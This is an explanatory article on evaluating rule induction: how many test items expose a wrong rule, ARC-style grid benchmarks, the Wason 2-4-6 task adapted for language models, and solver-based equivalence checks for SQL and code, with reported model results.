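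Researchers can also disagree about what a single neuron represents. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both dogs and cars, and researchers took it as a case of *superposition*, where a network uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, who worked on that line of research, now argues that this neuron is not such a case, and that many neurons that look mixed have one core function that branches out, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). The images tested so far are a finite sample, and both descriptions can fit the neuron's responses to them.

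## How can a test be built so that passing says more about the rule?

A wrong rule that misclassifies 10% of test items will classify n independently drawn items all correctly with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three items and 35% for ten. It takes 29 items to bring the probability below 5%.

| Items on which the rule is wrong | Passes 3 items | Passes 10 items | Items needed to bring this below 5% |
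|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 2,995 |

The chance that a passing rule is wrong depends both on how often wrong rules pass and on how common they are. Suppose half of all systems have found the target rule and the other half have a rule that is wrong on 10% of items. Then 42% of the systems that pass a three-item test have the wrong rule. That share falls to 26% with ten items and 4% with 29.

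The calculation also assumes the items are independent. If every test grid has its largest shape at the bottom, a solver that always picks the largest shape will pass, however many grids there are.

### Random items and chosen items

A tester who suspects a particular wrong rule can choose an item that the rule misclassifies. Among the eight objects, the target "red and round" and the rival "round, and either red or small" differ only on 001, the small round object that is not red. If one item in a thousand is 001, a random test needs 2,995 items to have a 95% chance of including it, while a tester who has thought of the rival needs only that one item. Batzoglou's generator does this when it adds worlds that eliminate surviving rivals.

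Random items give information about how often an unlisted rival is wrong, which chosen items do not. Any rule that is wrong on at least 10% of items has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 random ones, whether or not anyone thought of it. Neither method can exclude every unlisted rival, because if a finite test leaves some instances out, some rule agrees with the target on all the test items and differs from it elsewhere. Limiting the length of rules, as Batzoglou also did, removes many such rivals without anyone having to list them, but the short ones remain.

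The choice of test items can greatly change the result. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gave models pairs of grids from ARC-style puzzles and asked whether each pair followed the puzzle's rule. Some of the wrong pairs came from damaged versions of the reference program, some combined grids from different examples, and some contained mistakes that people had made or designed. On 50 new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted none of the outputs from damaged programs and 3% of the mismatched grids, but 47% of the human mistakes. People often go wrong by applying a related rule, so their mistakes resemble the outputs of a plausible rival rule. Without the human mistakes, the model would have seemed to reject nearly every wrong grid.

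### Ten test grids for each puzzle

Each of the 1,600 puzzles in ConceptARC-100, a set by Mondorf and colleagues, has three demonstrations and ten test grids, compared with three test grids in ConceptARC. A program defines each puzzle by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, as in "recolour the objects inside the rectangle", so it can easily produce extra grids.

Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight language models tested, got 63.5% of the test grids right. The table compares its results by puzzle with what we would expect if it had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right.

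| Result on a puzzle's ten grids | Qwen3.5-27B | Expected with equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | 93.2% | over 99.9% |
| All ten correct | 23.2% | 1.1% |

With one random test grid per puzzle, the model would have appeared to solve about 63% of the puzzles. The gap between 23.2% and 1.1% shows that its mistakes were concentrated in some puzzles rather than spread evenly. But on 70% of the puzzles, it got at least one grid right and at least one wrong.

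A missed grid does not prove that the rule was wrong. A solver that has the right rule but misapplies it on one grid in ten gets all ten grids right 35% of the time. A solver that makes no slips but has a rule that is wrong on 10% of grids does so equally often. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right in puzzles about centres but only 33% in puzzles about counting, where it could have had the right rule and miscounted.

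A puzzle can also be at fault. Before Mondorf and colleagues reviewed all of these puzzles by hand, 6.2% were faulty. For 68.9% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was answered correctly by at least one model, which is further evidence that those grids were solvable.

The three demonstrations may also be too few for some learners. VARC, a small network trained from scratch on the demonstrations, got all ten grids right in only 2% of puzzles with three per puzzle, but in 58.3% with 24. That was more than any of the language models did with three. VARC had no earlier training to help it choose between rules, so the result does not show how much a language model would gain from more demonstrations.

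### Separating the rule from its execution

If the solver writes its rule as a program, a computer can run it without mistakes. Beger, Yi and Mitchell asked five models to write a program for each of 400 older ARC puzzles and to use the rule in four other tasks: judging five pairs of grids, making a new pair, repairing a wrong pair, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. On the usual test, producing the correct output grid, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the puzzles, but it passed all five of the other tasks for only 37.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored much lower than Claude on output grids, at 63.4%, but about the same on all five tasks, at 38.6%.

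Part of the drop occurs because five tasks give a model five chances to fail. For a fairer comparison, GPT-5.4 was retested on 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each task once, and in 20.2% when given one task five times. Without the task of making a new pair, where results varied most, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Varying the task therefore seems to expose slightly more failures than repeating one.

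The programs also help explain the failures. When a model's program was right on the puzzle's own examples but another of the model's answers was wrong, that answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. So in most cases the model had written the rule correctly but failed to apply it. In the remaining cases, the program usually gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that it differed from the reference on cases the examples did not cover.

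More grids from the same generator add little once a program has passed many of them. On the 20 puzzles, 10,000 extra grids never changed whether a program passed. But when the grids came from another generator that allowed wider variations, accuracy on the programming task fell to roughly 3%. In one puzzle, all the demonstrations were three cells wide, but the second generator extended the rule to grids of other widths. The solver had little reason to expect that extension, so failing there is not clearly a mistake.

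Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can look for the rule even when the output is wrong. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) studied VARC, a network that represents each puzzle by a list of 512 numbers. The researchers gave VARC puzzles from its training again and let it adjust only this list. The new list was close to the original for 91% of the puzzles it solved and 77% of those it failed. VARC may therefore have found the rule in many of the failed puzzles, but it could also have memorized them during training.

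### Letting the learner choose the examples

A test can also let the learner choose which instances to ask about, as Wason did when he had students propose triples to find the rule behind 2, 4, 6. They gave a reason for each triple and could continue after announcing a wrong rule, in sessions that could last 45 minutes. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually found the rule, "three numbers in increasing order".

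A student who guessed "increasing by two" would hear "yes" for 8, 10, 12 and for every other triple that fits the guess. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 10, can show that it is too narrow. The six students whose first announced rule was correct had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it. The other students averaged 0.24.

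*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is better understood as a *positive test strategy*, in which people test cases that fit their current guess. Whether this strategy works depends on how the guess relates to the target rule.

| Guess, when the target is "increasing order" | Relation to the target | A triple that refutes it |
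|---|---|---|
| Increasing by two | narrower | 1, 2, 10, which breaks the guess but gets a yes |
| Any three numbers | broader | 6, 4, 2, which fits the guess but gets a no |
| Three even numbers | overlapping | either 1, 2, 3 or 6, 4, 2 |

Testing cases that fit is the only way to refute a guess that is too broad. Wason's starting triple suggests guesses that are too narrow, and testing cases that fit cannot refute those. Testing a triple that breaks the guess does not always help either. If the guess is "increasing by two", the triple 3, 2, 1 breaks both the guess and the target rule, so the answer is no whichever is correct.

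*FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts the task for language models. It uses categories of things because the models had probably seen the number version in training. For example, the hidden rule might be "animals", and the starting items a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a Tarsius glis, all from the narrower category of vertebrates. On each turn, the model either states a hypothesis and tests three new items, or guesses the rule. The game lasts up to 20 turns, and a wrong guess does not end it. The same model also acts as referee in a separate conversation.

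The researchers ran 100 games with each of 12 models. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75%, GPT-OSS-120B won 68%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the models that don't reason at length before answering, won 41%. Models that more often tested items fitting their own hypothesis tended to win less, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Such items made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 66% to 82% of the tests by models without extended reasoning. When a person checked a sample of the referees' answers, most referees were right 85% to 95% of the time, and their mistakes had no clear effect on who won.

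The correlation alone does not show that better tests cause success. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed a rule about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a", in 92% of the games it lost. It may have lost because it considered the wrong kind of rule, or it may have turned to spelling only after its better ideas had failed.

Jhaveri and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed how models chose their tests. They used number triples and told models either to try the opposite of their last triple in some respect or to look for two complementary rules at once. For the six models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. For the five that did not, the first instruction raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. Turning on reasoning in three Qwen models also increased success, even though they then made fewer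 tests that broke their guessed rules, so the choice of tests is not the only thing that matters.

A win in such a game can also overstate what the learner knows. Jhaveri and colleagues count a game as a success if any guess in 45 turns matches the target, even if the model later replaces that guess.

### Checking whether two rules are equivalent

If the learner states its rule, a tester can compare it directly with the reference. The simplest way is to ask another language model. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge three times whether a stated rule for a game matched the hidden one, and took the majority verdict. This works for rules in ordinary English, but a judge can overlook a difference that affects few cases. For example, "everything x points to is red" and "x points to something, and only to red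 things" sound alike, but only the first is true when x points to nothing.

If both rules are formal, a solver can look for an instance on which they disagree. For rules about a fixed list of yes/no attributes, it can in principle always determine whether such an instance exists, because there are finitely many combinations. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can always decide whether two first-order formulas agree on every finite world, but a solver can still check every world up to a given size. A world with one object and no arrows is enough to distinguish the two formulas about red objects.

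Researchers use this method to test systems that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The usual test runs the generated query and a human-written reference on one database and compares the results. Suppose one query asks for all records with a number above 1 and the other for those above 2. They give the same result on any database without a record whose number is 2. A solver treats the number as an unknown x, looks for a value that satisfies exactly one of x > 1 and x > 2, and finds x = 2.

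Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, applied such a search to ten systems on 1,533 questions, allowing up to five rows in each table. The systems' accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. The system that ranked first on the usual test fell to fourth, with its accuracy dropping from 71.3% to 57.8%. When the solver found a database on which two queries gave different results, it took under four seconds on average. Allowing more than three rows revealed few further differences.

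If the solver finds no difference, the queries may still differ on databases larger than those it checked. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, note this limit of bounded checking, and *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) warns that a finite search does not give an unlimited guarantee, even with a solver. The solver must also support the SQL features the queries use. SpotIt could handle at least 93% of the query pairs for every system in its main test, but only 51% to 61% on a newer benchmark with more complex queries.

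### Searching for an input that separates two rules

For programs in a general-purpose language, a tester can use *differential testing*, which looks for an input on which the candidate and the reference behave differently. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions. The learner starts with ten inputs and their outputs, can choose further inputs until it has seen 30 in total, and can submit a candidate for checking up to two times. If a check finds a difference, the learner receives the input that exposed it.

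OpenAI's o3-mini fitted all ten starting examples with its first program in 67.6% of problems, but only 38.9% of its first programs survived the search, so about four in ten of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong. A program that survives may still be wrong, because no search can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent.

Jha and Seshia describe a *distinguishing input query*, which, unlike these searches, needs no reference rule. The learner supplies its examples and its current rule, and a solver looks for another rule in the hypothesis class that also fits the examples. If the solver finds one, it returns that rule and an input on which the two rules disagree, and someone labels the input. With 111 and 110 positive and 011 negative, a learner that proposes "red" would get back "red and large" and the object 101, which is red but not large.

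The solver searches for rival rules, so the tester doesn't have to think of them. If the solver finds none, the current rule is the only one in the class that fits the examples. But it can't find rivals outside the class, such as the 15 other concepts that still fit after 101 is labeled.

| Check | What it costs | Wrong rules it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | about 3/*d* items to expose a rule that is wrong on a proportion *d* | those wrong only on rare items, or on kinds the source never produces |
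| Items chosen against known rivals | the work of thinking of the rivals | any rival not on the list |
| Several uses of one rule | several answers per puzzle, and programs to check them | those that agree with the target on everything the generator produces |
| Examples chosen by the learner | many turns, and a referee to answer | those the referee mistakes for the target |
| Renaming | a second copy of the puzzle | any that do not depend on names |
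| Language model as judge | a few extra answers from a model | those that sound like the target but differ in some cases |
| Solver with a size limit | a formal reference, and seconds of computing per pair in SpotIt | those that differ only in larger cases |
| Differential testing | a reference program and a search for each candidate | those whose differences the search does not reach |
| Distinguishing inputs | a fixed hypothesis class, and a label for each new input | any outside the class |

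### When the reference is wrong

A strict comparison with the reference also fails a learner for not reproducing the reference's faults. In one CodeARC problem, a model wrote a function that checks whether a list's items are all different. The search rejected it because the reference stops with an error on certain kinds of item and the model's version does not. In PotARCin, a pair of grids that breaks the designers' rule may still follow another rule that fits all the demonstrations.

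Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a generated query passed the usual test but differed from the reference. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the reference was wrong. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, and a misplaced "or" in the reference made it count some borderline results as abnormal. Both queries returned the same date of birth on the test database, so the usual test did not reveal the error. On 36 questions, all ten systems' queries passed the usual test but differed from the reference. The researchers found a faulty reference in 31 of these, an ambiguous question in three, and a mistake by the systems in two.
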